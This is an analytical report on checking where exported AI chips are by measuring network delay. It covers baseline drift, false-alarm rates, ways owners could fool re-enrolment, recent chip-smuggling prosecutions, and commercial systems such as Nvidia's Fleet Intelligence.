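The verifier therefore needs a way to cancel a bad baseline and record a new one. Pinning failed partly because recovery was too hard, but a recovery process that is too easy would let a dishonest owner get a moved chip approved.

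### How delays change over months

As long as a route stays the same, the fastest of many round trips should hardly change, because the cables stay the same length. Queues come and go during the day, so the verifier should spread its measurements over different hours. The route itself may change because a cable fails or an internet provider finds a cheaper or less busy path, and the chip's owner may not know. The delay then jumps to a new level and stays there until the route changes again.

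Some of these changes affect whole regions. In September 2025, damage to undersea cables in the Red Sea pushed traffic between Europe and Asia onto other routes and raised delays. To see how this would affect a location check, suppose that a verifier in Frankfurt measures chips in Mumbai, and that a detour adds 3,000 kilometres of cable in each direction. The round trip gets longer by:

2 × 3,000 / 200 = 30 milliseconds

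With a tolerance of 2 milliseconds, every chip in Mumbai would fail the check from Frankfurt on the same day, although none had moved. A landmark in Mumbai would measure no change, because its messages would not use the broken cable. Nearby landmarks therefore keep a baseline valid for longer, as well as giving a tighter distance limit.

The verifier should keep the old baseline after an event like this. It can store the new delays as a temporary baseline until the repair. If traffic then returns to its old route, the delays of chips that have not moved should return to roughly their old values, and the verifier should investigate any chip whose delay stays high.

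How often a baseline would expire is uncertain. Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented GPUs were snapshots, so they cannot show how long a stored delay remains valid. A verifier could collect the missing evidence before it enrolled any chips. In the system IAPS outlines, landmarks measure one another regularly because network conditions change. A year of these measurements would show how often delays between fixed points jump and by how much. Landmarks probably have better connections than many chip owners, though, so the verifier should treat the results as a best case.

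### Changes inside the data centre

A new switch inside a building usually changes the round-trip time by far less than a millisecond, but a new internet provider can change the delay to every landmark, sometimes by many milliseconds, with some delays rising and others falling.

The verifier also needs to respond when a connection gets faster. Suppose an upgrade cuts a chip's delay from 20 milliseconds to 12. If the verifier keeps the old baseline, the owner can use the spare 8 milliseconds to hide a move of 800 kilometres. The verifier should therefore lower the baseline soon after a chip begins to reply faster, once it has checked that the landmark is working properly, but it should be much more reluctant to raise a baseline.

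Lawful resale changes a chip's owner, address and delays at once, while its key stays the same. IAPS would require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of use. Experience with SSH suggests that some owners would fail to do so. Ylonen found that about 90% of the SSH keys that granted access at several large financial institutions were unused, because nobody had removed them when they were no longer needed. A chip registry could fill up with scrapped chips in the same way, making it harder for the verifier to notice chips that had gone missing for other reasons.

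Chips also fail, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. That figure comes from *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which covered 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois.

| GPU | Number | Days observed | Replaced | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 448 | 895 | 4 | Would not start |
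| H100 | 608 | 146 | 2 | Memory errors that the chip could not repair |

The GPUs ran for about 1,342 GPU-years in total, so six replacements give a rate of about 0.45% a year. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only six replacements. If failures happen independently, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.16% to 0.97%. In a fleet of a million chips, that would mean about 1,600 to 9,700 replacements a year, with a central estimate of about 4,500. Other data centres may also run their chips harder or replace them sooner.

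Temporary failures are far more common than replacements. Delta's A100 servers were available about 99.4% of the time and its H100 servers about 99.3%, an average of nine or ten minutes out of service each day. Some failures lasted much longer. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error that put a server out of use for 19 hours and a fault in a GPU's control processor that did so for 23 hours.

### A thousand false alarms a week

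Suppose that a verifier checks one million chips every week and that each check has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms a week

A thousand false alarms a week is 52,000 a year. Suppose also that owners secretly move 100 of the million chips each year, and that the check detects every move. There would be about two real alarms a week, so an investigator who picked an alarm at random would have about one chance in 500 of finding a moved chip. Staff could easily come to ignore the alarms, like the SSH users who stopped reading their warnings.

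IAPS recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious pattern continues. How much this helps depends on what caused the alarms. The table compares two extreme cases, assuming 500 data centres with 2,000 chips each.

| Cause of the false alarms | Left after one repeat | Enquiries if the verifier also groups alarms by site |
|---|---|---|
| Brief faults that affect one chip at a time | 1 a week | 1 a week |
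| Lasting route changes that affect a whole site | 1,000 a week on average | 1 every two weeks |

If brief faults affect chips independently, a repeat measurement has the same 0.1% chance of a false alarm, which leaves about one false alarm a week, fewer than the two real ones. Repeating the measurement doesn't remove false alarms caused by a lasting route change, because the new delay is still there the next day. But a route change sets off all 2,000 alarms at a site together, so an average of 1,000 a week means one affected site every two weeks. The verifier would investigate 26 cases a year instead of 52,000 separate alarms.

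A real verifier would face a mixture of the two, so it makes sense to repeat the measurement and then group whatever remains. It should also group chips by server, because Delta's servers hold four or eight GPUs that would normally move together.

Grouping also helps the verifier find suspicious cases. If 50 chips at a site have new delays and the other 1,950 do not, a change in the site's shared connection probably isn't the cause. But an owner who moves all 2,000 chips together could produce the same pattern as a route change, so the verifier must not dismiss an alarm just because it affects the whole site. With only 26 such cases a year, it could ask the internet provider about each one. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously as a first line of detection and following up anomalies with video or on-site inspections.

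Missed checks would create more work than false alarms. If Delta's availability is typical, between 6,000 and 7,000 of the million chips would be in servers that were out of service at any moment. A verifier who gave each chip one chance to reply would therefore see six or seven times as many missed checks as false alarms. A second attempt two or three days later would resolve checks missed because of faults like the 19-hour and 23-hour ones at Delta, but it would also let any owner leave a check unanswered for that long without being questioned.

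### Why re-enrolment is a new first use

When the verifier replaces a baseline, later checks depend on what was true at that moment, as they did after the original enrolment. The owner may be in a stronger position this time, because an owner who can request a new baseline at any time can wait until they have a buyer and a plan.

The owner could exploit a verifier that updates baselines automatically by adding delay gradually. Suppose the tolerance is 2 milliseconds and the verifier stores the latest delay as the new baseline after each successful weekly check. An owner who adds 1 millisecond of padding a week never fails a check, because the verifier compares each delay only with the previous week's. After 20 weeks the baseline is 20 milliseconds higher, and the owner can remove the padding and move the chip up to 2,000 kilometres further away.

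To prevent it, the verifier should keep the original baseline and measure the total change since then. Automatic updates could lower the stored delay but never raise it. The distance limit from enrolment is a second barrier, as long as the verifier applies the same limit after every update. Hardware fingerprints need similar protection if the verifier updates them to allow for ageing.

A staged outage exploits another assumption, that a chip is still in the same place when it comes back online. The owner reports a power failure or a network upgrade, takes the chips offline, and reconnects them at another site, where their delays are different. A real event provides even better cover. After a major cable cut, thousands of honest owners might need new baselines in the same week, and the verifier would be under pressure to approve them in bulk. Temporary baselines reduce this pressure because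 they let honest owners keep working without the verifier permanently accepting the new delays.

The verifier could also ask for more evidence after a long gap in a server's responses than after a short one. Nobody can unplug a server, take it to another country and restart it in ten minutes, but two days is long enough to fly it to most of the world.

An owner might also report a chip as broken and sell it. At a large site, an unusual number of failures would attract attention, but the expected number is uncertain. The range calculated from Delta's six replacements is wide enough that about 8,000 false reports a year could go unnoticed in a fleet of a million chips. Claims about spare chips cause a similar problem. Cui and colleagues project that a large system needs about 5% spare capacity to keep its jobs running 99.9% of the time, so an owner may have a good reason to hold unused chips,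 or may falsely claim that missing chips are spares. The best way to check either claim is to see the chip. A maker could demand the broken chip before supplying a replacement, and an inspector could ask the owner to switch on a sample of the spares.

### Rules for accepting a new baseline

The verifier could ask for several kinds of evidence before it accepts a new baseline. Each covers a different part of the problem.

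| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The owner's explanation, if an outside party confirms it | Whether the owner moved chips during a real upgrade |
| An unchanged neighbouring chip | The shared network has not changed | Whether the owner moved all the chips together |
| A fresh distance limit | The chip is outside forbidden territory, if its identity is secure | Moves within permitted territory |
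| An inspection | The chip is in the declared building | What happens after the visit |

Giving advance notice of a change takes little effort and lets the verifier prepare. An internet provider can confirm that a site has ordered a new connection, and the buyer of a resold chip can confirm the sale. Owners cannot predict cable cuts and other sudden failures, so rejecting every unannounced change would penalize honest owners.

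For a planned upgrade, the verifier could also require the data centre to keep its old internet connection for, say, a day after the new one starts. The verifier would time the chip over the old connection, confirm that it matched the baseline, and then time it over the new connection a few minutes later. If the chip proved its identity both times, it could not have gone far in between. Wendlandt and colleagues mention a similar method for websites, in which the owner signs a new key with the old one so that the old key can be used to check the new one. The data centre's owner could still pad the new connection with extra delay to prepare for a later move, so the verifier would also have to apply a distance limit.

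Neighbouring chips are mainly useful for exposing false explanations. If an owner blames a route change but other chips on the same connection have kept their old delays, the explanation is probably wrong. If all the chips' delays have changed together, that is weaker evidence that the explanation is true, because the owner can fake it. For example, if the owner moves some of the chips and their delays rise by 10 milliseconds, the owner can add 10 milliseconds of padding to the chips left behind. This trick fails if the move shortens the delay to any landmark, because padding cannot make the remaining chips reply faster.

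A new distance limit does not depend on the owner's explanation. The verifier applies the acceptance rule from the first enrolment to the new delay. This may be enough for most re-enrolments if the only purpose is to keep chips out of a particular country. Inspections are most worthwhile at sites that fail the rule.

Inspectors do not always have to travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs in which local staff carry a camera and a remote auditor directs them, giving unexpected instructions to make the video harder to fake. They also suggest comparing serial numbers first and then using a running chip's key to verify its identity, since labels are easy to forge.

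Another proposal is to ask the owner to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it likely that the chip was already in the country, especially if the owner must use an established delivery company. But the check does not show which building the chip came from, and the chip must be enrolled again when it returns to service.

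Together, these rules could remove the need for a visit for every change. The verifier could accept lower delays automatically and approve a planned increase if the owner provides an overlap and the chip passes a fresh distance limit. It could inspect sites where chips were silent for a long time, where the distance limit fails, or where only some of the chips changed. It should also inspect a random sample of the changes it would otherwise approve, because an owner who knows exactly which changes escape inspection can disguise a move as one of them.

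## Smuggling cases and the question of who vouches for the first measurement

The rules for replacing a baseline help only if the first baseline was sound. Court records and news reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that smugglers often take AI chips before a verifier could have measured them. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* gives the official American count as 17 defendants in six investigations, and prosecutors in Taiwan have also brought a case. Two American cases, the Taiwanese case and a news report about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek are detailed enough to show when the chips left.

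### New labels in American warehouses

In *Criminal Complaint*, a sworn statement, US Commerce Department agent Fox (2025) describes a smuggling network that had been active since at least November 2023. Buyers in the network allegedly said that their Nvidia chips were for customers in the United States, or in places such as Taiwan and Thailand that needed no export licence. People in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with labels bearing the name SANDKYAN, apparently an invented company. The export papers described the goods as adapters or similar parts, and some of the chips travelled to China through Singapore and Malaysia. No step on this route required anyone to install the chips before they left the United States.

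The smugglers took less on trust than the export system did. In May 2025 the government detained a batch of chips at a warehouse in New Jersey. The network believed an undercover agent had stolen the chips, and one member offered $1 million for their release, but insisted on an inspection first and had six people sent to do it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* reports that a Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty and that the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Bloomberg's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025) values the chips involved at $160 million or more. Fox wrote the statement to support a criminal charge, so its account of the other participants is an allegation.

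### Dummy servers for the auditors

The largest American case concerns Super Micro, a Californian company that builds AI servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises a March 2026 indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. Between late April and mid-May 2025, at least $510 million of servers allegedly reached China this way.

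The buyer still had to show the servers to auditors, so the defendants allegedly filled its warehouses with thousands of dummies, or non-working replicas. Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The television station KEYT reports allegations that one auditor was elsewhere, being entertained at the buyer's expense, and that Sun supplied photos and videos of the dummies instead. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) adds that Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data centre space for all its servers.

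Some of the same dummies were allegedly on display again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department sent an inspector. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and Chang is still at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

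### A site that could not run the servers

In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over 130 servers with Nvidia B300 chips (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs*, a trading firm called Flying Tiger Tech ordered the servers and declared that it would install them in Taiwan. An order of eight or more servers triggered a site inspection, so Flying Tiger named a commercial data centre, although it had only a price quotation from the operator and no lease.

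The inspectors visited in September 2025 and found a working data centre without the racks, power or bandwidth to run 130 such servers, but nobody objected. A sales manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly told headquarters that the inspection was complete, and Super Micro approved the sale. Of the first 74 servers, 16 allegedly went directly to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia, and 8 went through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme failed when the defendants declared the other 56 for export to Japan and needed a permit, for which they allegedly submitted forged documents.

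### Dismantled after passing inspection

The fourth case has the weakest evidence. The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cites six unnamed people who said that DeepSeek was using several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips. Smugglers had reportedly sent the chips to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then taken the servers apart and imported the pieces into China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the smugglers installed the chips, waited for companies that develop server equipment to inspect them, and then took them out. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* notes that the smugglers reportedly preferred eight-chip servers, which are easier to transport.

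Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia denies claims of DeepSeek using banned Blackwell AI chips*. No court has tested the account, but it matters here because it is the only one of the four in which a location check could have recorded a true baseline.

### When the chips leave

| Case | Declared destination | Inspection | When the chips left for China |
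|---|---|---|---|
| Houston network | United States, Taiwan or Thailand | None described | Before installation |
| Super Micro | Southeast Asia | Of dummies, after the servers had gone | Apparently before installation |
| Flying Tiger Tech | Taiwan | Of the site, before delivery | Before installation |
| DeepSeek | Unnamed permitted countries | Of the installed servers | After installation |

Other evidence suggests that smuggling happens early in a chip's life. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes two more American cases. In one, 400 A100 chips went through Malaysia and Thailand. In the other, $300 million worth of servers allegedly went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a country that imported the chips legally, and that shipments can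 range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

A network check cannot detect any of this while the chips are in their boxes. If the new owner later connects one in China, an unattended enrolment without a distance limit will record that location as normal. With a limit, the chip would fail the check, but only if it contacted the verifier.

However, the cases may exaggerate how common early diversion is. Relabelled boxes and false customs forms leave evidence that investigators know how to find, while a data centre that closes a few months after passing its inspection may look like a failed business. Smugglers also had no reason to install chips before diverting them when nobody was going to check their location. If location checks became common, more smugglers would probably copy the method in the DeepSeek report, which appears to have been a response to inspections.

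### Recording identity at the factory

The labels in the Houston and Super Micro cases were easy to change because they were stickers. A key or fingerprint that the maker records before sale stays with the chip when somebody replaces the sticker. This approach also costs little, since recent Nvidia chips already have keys. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work for location checks would cost under $1 million.

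Mobile phone networks use a similar method. Each phone has a unique number, IAPS explains, and the network refuses any phone whose number is on a list of stolen phones. Factory enrolment of chips would be less effective. A phone is of little use without a network, but a smuggled chip can work for years in a closed data centre without contacting a landmark, so the verifier would know which chip was missing without knowing where it was.

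### A deadline for first contact

IAPS treats a chip that never reports its location as suspicious. A verifier could turn this into a rule by setting a deadline for each chip's first contact and, if a chip misses it, requiring the buyer to explain why.

Suppose the buyer in the Super Micro case had been required to connect each server within 60 days of delivery. For the servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, the deadline would have passed by mid-July, weeks before the audit that counted 2,107 servers and five months before the Commerce Department's inspection. The dummies would not have helped, because a replica with no working parts cannot sign a message. The real servers would have had to reply, and from China their replies should have taken too long to meet a distance limit set for Southeast Asia.

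If the deadline for enrolling a chip were counted from the date of export, smugglers could avoid it by concealing the export. The Houston network allegedly told suppliers that some chips were staying in the United States and told customs that the goods were adapters, so no record would have shown an export of AI chips and the countdown would never have started. Counting from the date the maker or server builder ships the chip avoids this problem, but it means that domestic buyers have to enrol their chips too.

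The main burden falls on honest buyers, because some buy chips before their building has enough power and others keep spares in storage. The verifier would have to grant extensions, and a smuggler could ask for one too. Cankaya warns of this difficulty in checks on international agreements, where a cheater who can blame a malfunction has less to fear from an alarm. Before granting an extension, the verifier could require the buyer to switch on a random sample of the stored chips or show the chips to an inspector.

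A deadline also does nothing about a chip that makes its first contact on time from the right place and leaves the following week.

### Comparing the delay with a declared destination

A chip registry gives the verifier a declared location to compare with the first measurement. If a buyer declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur and its replies are too slow for that location, the verifier can ask why before accepting a baseline.

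How much this comparison can prove depends on the destination. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,800 kilometres away. Under the acceptance rule, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur could rule out Hainan if the baseline and tolerance added up to less than 18 milliseconds, which a well-connected data centre in the city should manage easily. Taipei is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a landmark there would need a total below 2 milliseconds. The 74 servers that allegedly left Taiwan would therefore have needed a much stricter check than those that left Southeast Asia.

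The verifier could also use a registry to find problems unrelated to delay, for example by adding up the chips declared for one building and checking whether it has enough power for them. Both the Super Micro buyer and Flying Tiger allegedly lacked the data centre space for what they had bought and used misleading documents to hide it.

Building the registry would require new reporting rules. Avellar and Grunewald explain that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the export controls, has records of shipments but generally not of what is at a site today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, although certain approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year. Resales are even harder to track. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know of a plan to divert the chips.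 A registry that covered sales between foreign companies would also need help from foreign governments.

The comparison does not stop a smuggler who controls a real data centre in Malaysia, because the smuggler can truthfully declare that site, enrol the chips there and pass every comparison on the first day.

### An inspected installation

The Super Micro indictment is a reason to be strict about what an inspector does at the site. Avellar and Grunewald recommend three steps, each of which addresses one of the alleged tricks: comparing the credentials of the company's representatives with names supplied in advance, testing whether the equipment works, and checking the labels for signs of tampering.

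During the first measurement, the inspector could also choose some chips at random, use their own equipment to send each one a fresh challenge, and check the signature on the reply while the landmarks time the same chips.

In the Taiwanese case, the inspectors apparently saw that the site was unsuitable, but the sale went ahead. A senior sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwan subsidiary allegedly coached the buyer through the review, and another manager allegedly took a share of the commissions after learning where the servers were going. Whoever vouches for a first measurement should have no income that depends on the sale and should report directly to the verifier.

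Inspections are expensive and take time to arrange. Avellar and Grunewald say that BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, and they would like accredited private auditors to do much of the work. No such accreditation system exists yet. Business Today reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, in 2024 and made its on-site check in June 2025. An owner could move many servers in that time. The authorities have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

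The result of an honest inspection also goes out of date quickly. If the DeepSeek report is right, the smugglers showed the inspectors real, installed chips and dismantled the servers afterwards. Repeated location checks would help, because the chips would have stopped responding as soon as the servers were taken apart. That would be too late to save those chips, but soon enough for the maker to stop selling to the same buyer.

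### Random return requests

Requests to send chips to a nearby embassy or trade office work because the owner cannot predict which chips the verifier will choose. In the Taiwanese case, 74 of the 130 servers allegedly went to China. If the other 56 were still in Taiwan, a request for one chip from each of three random servers would have missed every absent server with a probability of:

(56 × 55 × 54) / (130 × 129 × 128) ≈ 0.08

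Three requests would therefore have had about a 92% chance of exposing the scheme. Smaller thefts are harder to find. If 5% of the chips are missing at a site with 10,000, 50 requests have about a 92% chance of including one of them, but if 1% are missing, the chance is only about 40%.

Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centres already replace broken chips, and BIS could lend a substitute while a chip is away. The burden on embassies and trade offices would be greater. They would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a forged serial number or a replica. To detect replicas reliably, the staff would also need equipment to switch the chip on and check its key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

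The time limit still leaves a gap. An owner with 48 hours may be able to fly a chip back from China once and hand it to a local courier, but repeated requests make this risky because each trip passes through customs. A shorter deadline would make it harder, but would also cause more late deliveries by honest owners.

### Why accept an imperfect first measurement?

Unattended enrolment with a distance limit is far cheaper than any check that involves people or shipping. A worldwide network of landmarks would cost $12.5 million a year at the upper estimate, which is about 2.5% of the value of the servers that allegedly left for China in those few weeks of 2025. It could also cover every connected chip, whereas inspectors would reach only a fraction of the sites.

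The check would also have required a signed reply from a working chip within a few milliseconds of the right city, which several of the alleged schemes could not have supplied. Relabelled boxes, false leases and dummy servers can fool people who look at labels and documents, but they can't produce that reply. A smuggler could still defeat the check, but would first have to rent space in a suitable data centre, pay for power and install the servers, which costs money and creates more witnesses.

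Many owners would not go to that trouble. A reseller with a few dozen chips, or an employee who steals some, may not think about landmarks until an alarm has gone off.

The argument against the check is that the best-prepared smugglers can pass it most easily. An owner who installs the chips properly, enrols them and waits a month before moving them will have a cleaner record than an honest company whose internet provider keeps changing routes. If the verifier uses alarms to decide where to send inspectors, it also becomes less likely to inspect the prepared smuggler.

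In a similar case alleged in Taiwan, Flying Tiger was on Super Micro's list of approved buyers and ordered through Albatron, an established, publicly listed distributor. According to Tom's Hardware, this kept Super Micro from examining where Flying Tiger's money came from. A stored baseline could likewise take the place of later checks, as the early approval did here.

The verifier can limit the damage by recording how it obtained each baseline. A baseline measurement that nobody witnessed should count only as evidence that a particular chip once replied from within a certain distance. It should not exempt the site from random inspections or return requests, and a government should not accept it as proof that an export licence's conditions are being met.

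### Which owners does it work on?

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what the owner stands to lose. IAPS's example of a minimally adversarial owner is an international company that regulators supervise closely or that relies on their good opinion. Unattended enrolment is probably enough for such a company, because it would gain little from hiding a few chips and its reports to the registry are likely to be accurate anyway.

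A covertly adversarial owner has the means to prepare a false first measurement but does not want to be caught. Cankaya takes a rule for this kind of adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay if:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

The Taiwanese shipments reportedly made $21.21 million in profit. A loss of about $24 million would cancel out that gain if the chance of detection were 90%, but the loss would have to be about $212 million if the chance were 10%. Prison sentences and lost supplies count towards the loss too, though they are harder to quantify. Unattended enrolment does little to raise the chance of catching an owner who has prepared for it. Random inspections and return requests raise it much more, because the owner cannot know which chips the verifier will choose and has to be ready with all of them.

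The rule offers no protection against an openly adversarial owner, who does not mind being caught. A company in China that already has the chips can keep them off the verifier's network. The registry will show that the chips are missing, but the only practical response is to prevent the next shipment.

Smuggled chips usually pass through more than one kind of owner. The company that buys them in Southeast Asia behaves like a covert adversary while it wants more deliveries. After the last delivery it has much less to lose, and Grunewald told Transformer that the shell companies in these schemes disappear. The verifier therefore has the most influence while the buyer is still waiting for chips. Super Micro approved Flying Tiger's order in batches of 2, 64 and 64 servers. A seller could hold back each batch until every server in the previous one had enrolled from the declared site, with an inspector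 present for the first large batch. Under that rule, a buyer who diverted the second batch would never have received the third. Smaller batches would reduce the possible loss further, but they would also slow down every honest customer filling a data centre.

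## Pilots, products and proposed rules

A seller needs a working way to enrol chips before it can hold back a shipment until the previous one has enrolled. The closest system in commercial use is Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service from Nvidia. A prototype exists for H100 chips, and Lucid Computing is planning a trial in Europe. An older method from cloud computing stores a location tag in each server.

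| System | First record | Who makes it | Later comparison | After a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, integrity check | Approved values for each firmware version | Nvidia | Signed measurements from the GPU | The owner sees a failed check |
| Fleet Intelligence, location | The server's location group | The owner | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| H100 prototype | No baseline described | Nobody | Delay against a distance limit | Not disclosed |
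| Lucid Computing's trial | The server's identity and audited location | Added hardware and an auditor | Not disclosed for location | Published findings and repairs |
| Location tag | The server's declared place | An administrator | The tag against a list of allowed places | Sensitive work stays off the server |

None of the published descriptions mentions storing a chip's early delays and comparing later ones with them.

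### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an optional way for companies to look after their GPUs. The owner installs a program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud, but cannot change how a GPU works.

The announcement did not mention timing, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software could also measure how long messages take to travel between a customer's systems and Nvidia's servers. This would locate a chip about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work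 against smuggling.

Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* explains how an owner enrols a server. The owner creates a temporary code, called a token, or reuses an unexpired one. They then install the agent and run a command that contains the token, and the server appears in the inventory within about five minutes. Its location group, which Nvidia calls a compute zone, starts as "Unassigned". The owner then creates zones for data centres, states or countries and assigns each server to one.

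The location in the inventory is therefore the owner's claim. If an owner moved a server to another country without changing its zone, the entry would stay the same. The guide describes alerts for faults such as low memory, but none for a server whose delay does not fit its zone. Nvidia may make this comparison without publishing it.

The integrity check is better documented. In a post from May 2026, when the service became generally available, Nvidia describes the check as a form of attestation. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings, an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, and the owner's dashboard shows whether the GPU passed.

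The check runs every day or whenever the owner asks. It compares the GPU with Nvidia's reference values, not with the GPU's own first record, so two genuine chips with the same approved firmware would both pass. A verifier that had stored the first chip's key could detect a swap, but Nvidia's guide doesn't describe an alert for this.

Attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two newest generations. The service can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, but cannot prove that a Hopper chip is genuine.

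Nvidia has not disclosed whether the timed messages carry a GPU's signature. If the service collects the timing and the signature separately, it is open to a mix-and-match attack, in which the server answers the timed messages from the approved site while the GPU provides the signature from elsewhere.

Nvidia could build a baseline check on top of this service, since the agent already contacts its servers regularly. It would have to store each chip's key and first delays for the chip's whole working life, where the owner could not change them. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, and the owner can change that period. If the first delays were deleted after a year and the owner had added padding slowly, Nvidia could compare new delays only with ones that already included some of the padding.

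### From an option to a requirement

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs and would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by BIS, the export control agency.

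The announcement gives no start date. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has also not said which chip generations the rule covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has not explained how it will check location during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not published any enforcement procedure or penalty. The agent can only read data, so it cannot shut down a GPU after a failed check, but Nvidia could still refuse to sell the company more chips.

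An owner can download the inventory report as a CSV file, a plain table that anyone can edit. An auditor who accepted that file from the owner would have to trust the owner to be honest about the zones and not to have altered the file. It would be safer for BIS to get the records directly from Nvidia, along with the signed GPU measurements and the raw delays.

Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the products are still there. Staff on such a visit could witness a chip's first measurements, so that its enrolment is not unattended. But Nvidia earns money from the sales it would be checking, so a BIS inspector or an independent auditor would be a more convincing witness.

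Location checks do not show who is using a neocloud's chips. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving them, and the chips would still pass every check. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals, and Nvidia says it is applying the rule worldwide.

### The H100 prototype

The only published result from the H100 prototype is that it worked. Avellar and Grunewald say the method checks whether a chip is within a feasible distance of a landmark. This is a distance limit and needs no baseline. They say Nvidia's own location software uses the same principle and will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

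Avellar and Grunewald also outline how a full system could work. The chip's maker would give each chip a secret key, update its firmware to answer timed challenges, and run the landmarks. BIS would periodically ask exporters or owners to start an exchange between a chip and the nearest landmark.

Letting the owner start the exchange is convenient for honest companies, whose firewalls may block unexpected messages from outside. But it gives a dishonest owner time to prepare, for example by reconnecting a chip that had been offline. One nearby landmark may be enough to enforce a distance limit, but a baseline check needs several, so BIS would do better to choose both the time and the landmarks for that check.

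### Lucid Computing's planned attacks

Lucid Computing plans to test whether its system can withstand a skilled opponent. It is installing equipment in two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded European research institute that runs clusters for domestic use. The servers will do ordinary work during the tests. The institute has authority over the red team, the specialists who will try to break the system. Lucid will not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree before testing on how to publish the results, including failures.

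In the design, a new control board starts before the rest of the server. It checks the firmware of other components, gives the server an identity and signs readings of the server's power use. An audit links that identity to a physical place. Other equipment limits and records network traffic. A separate device in the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of the jobs the servers should be running.

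One of the trial's targets is an unauthorised move of the GPUs, but Lucid does not explain which signal should reveal it or whether the system will store early delay measurements for comparison. The control board's identity would not be enough to reveal a move, because it would travel with the server. The red team also plans to replace firmware, fake attestations and tamper with the hardware, so the trial covers physical attacks that Nvidia, Intel and AMD exclude from their own security promises.

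Lucid has announced targets but no results. The project is due to last 18 months, and even a complete success would leave the rate of false alarms uncertain. If the system checked all 16 GPUs once a week over that time, it would make about 16 × 78 = 1,248 checks. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it should produce about one false alarm, and it could easily produce none. The GPUs are also in two servers at one site, so many of the checks would succeed or fail together.

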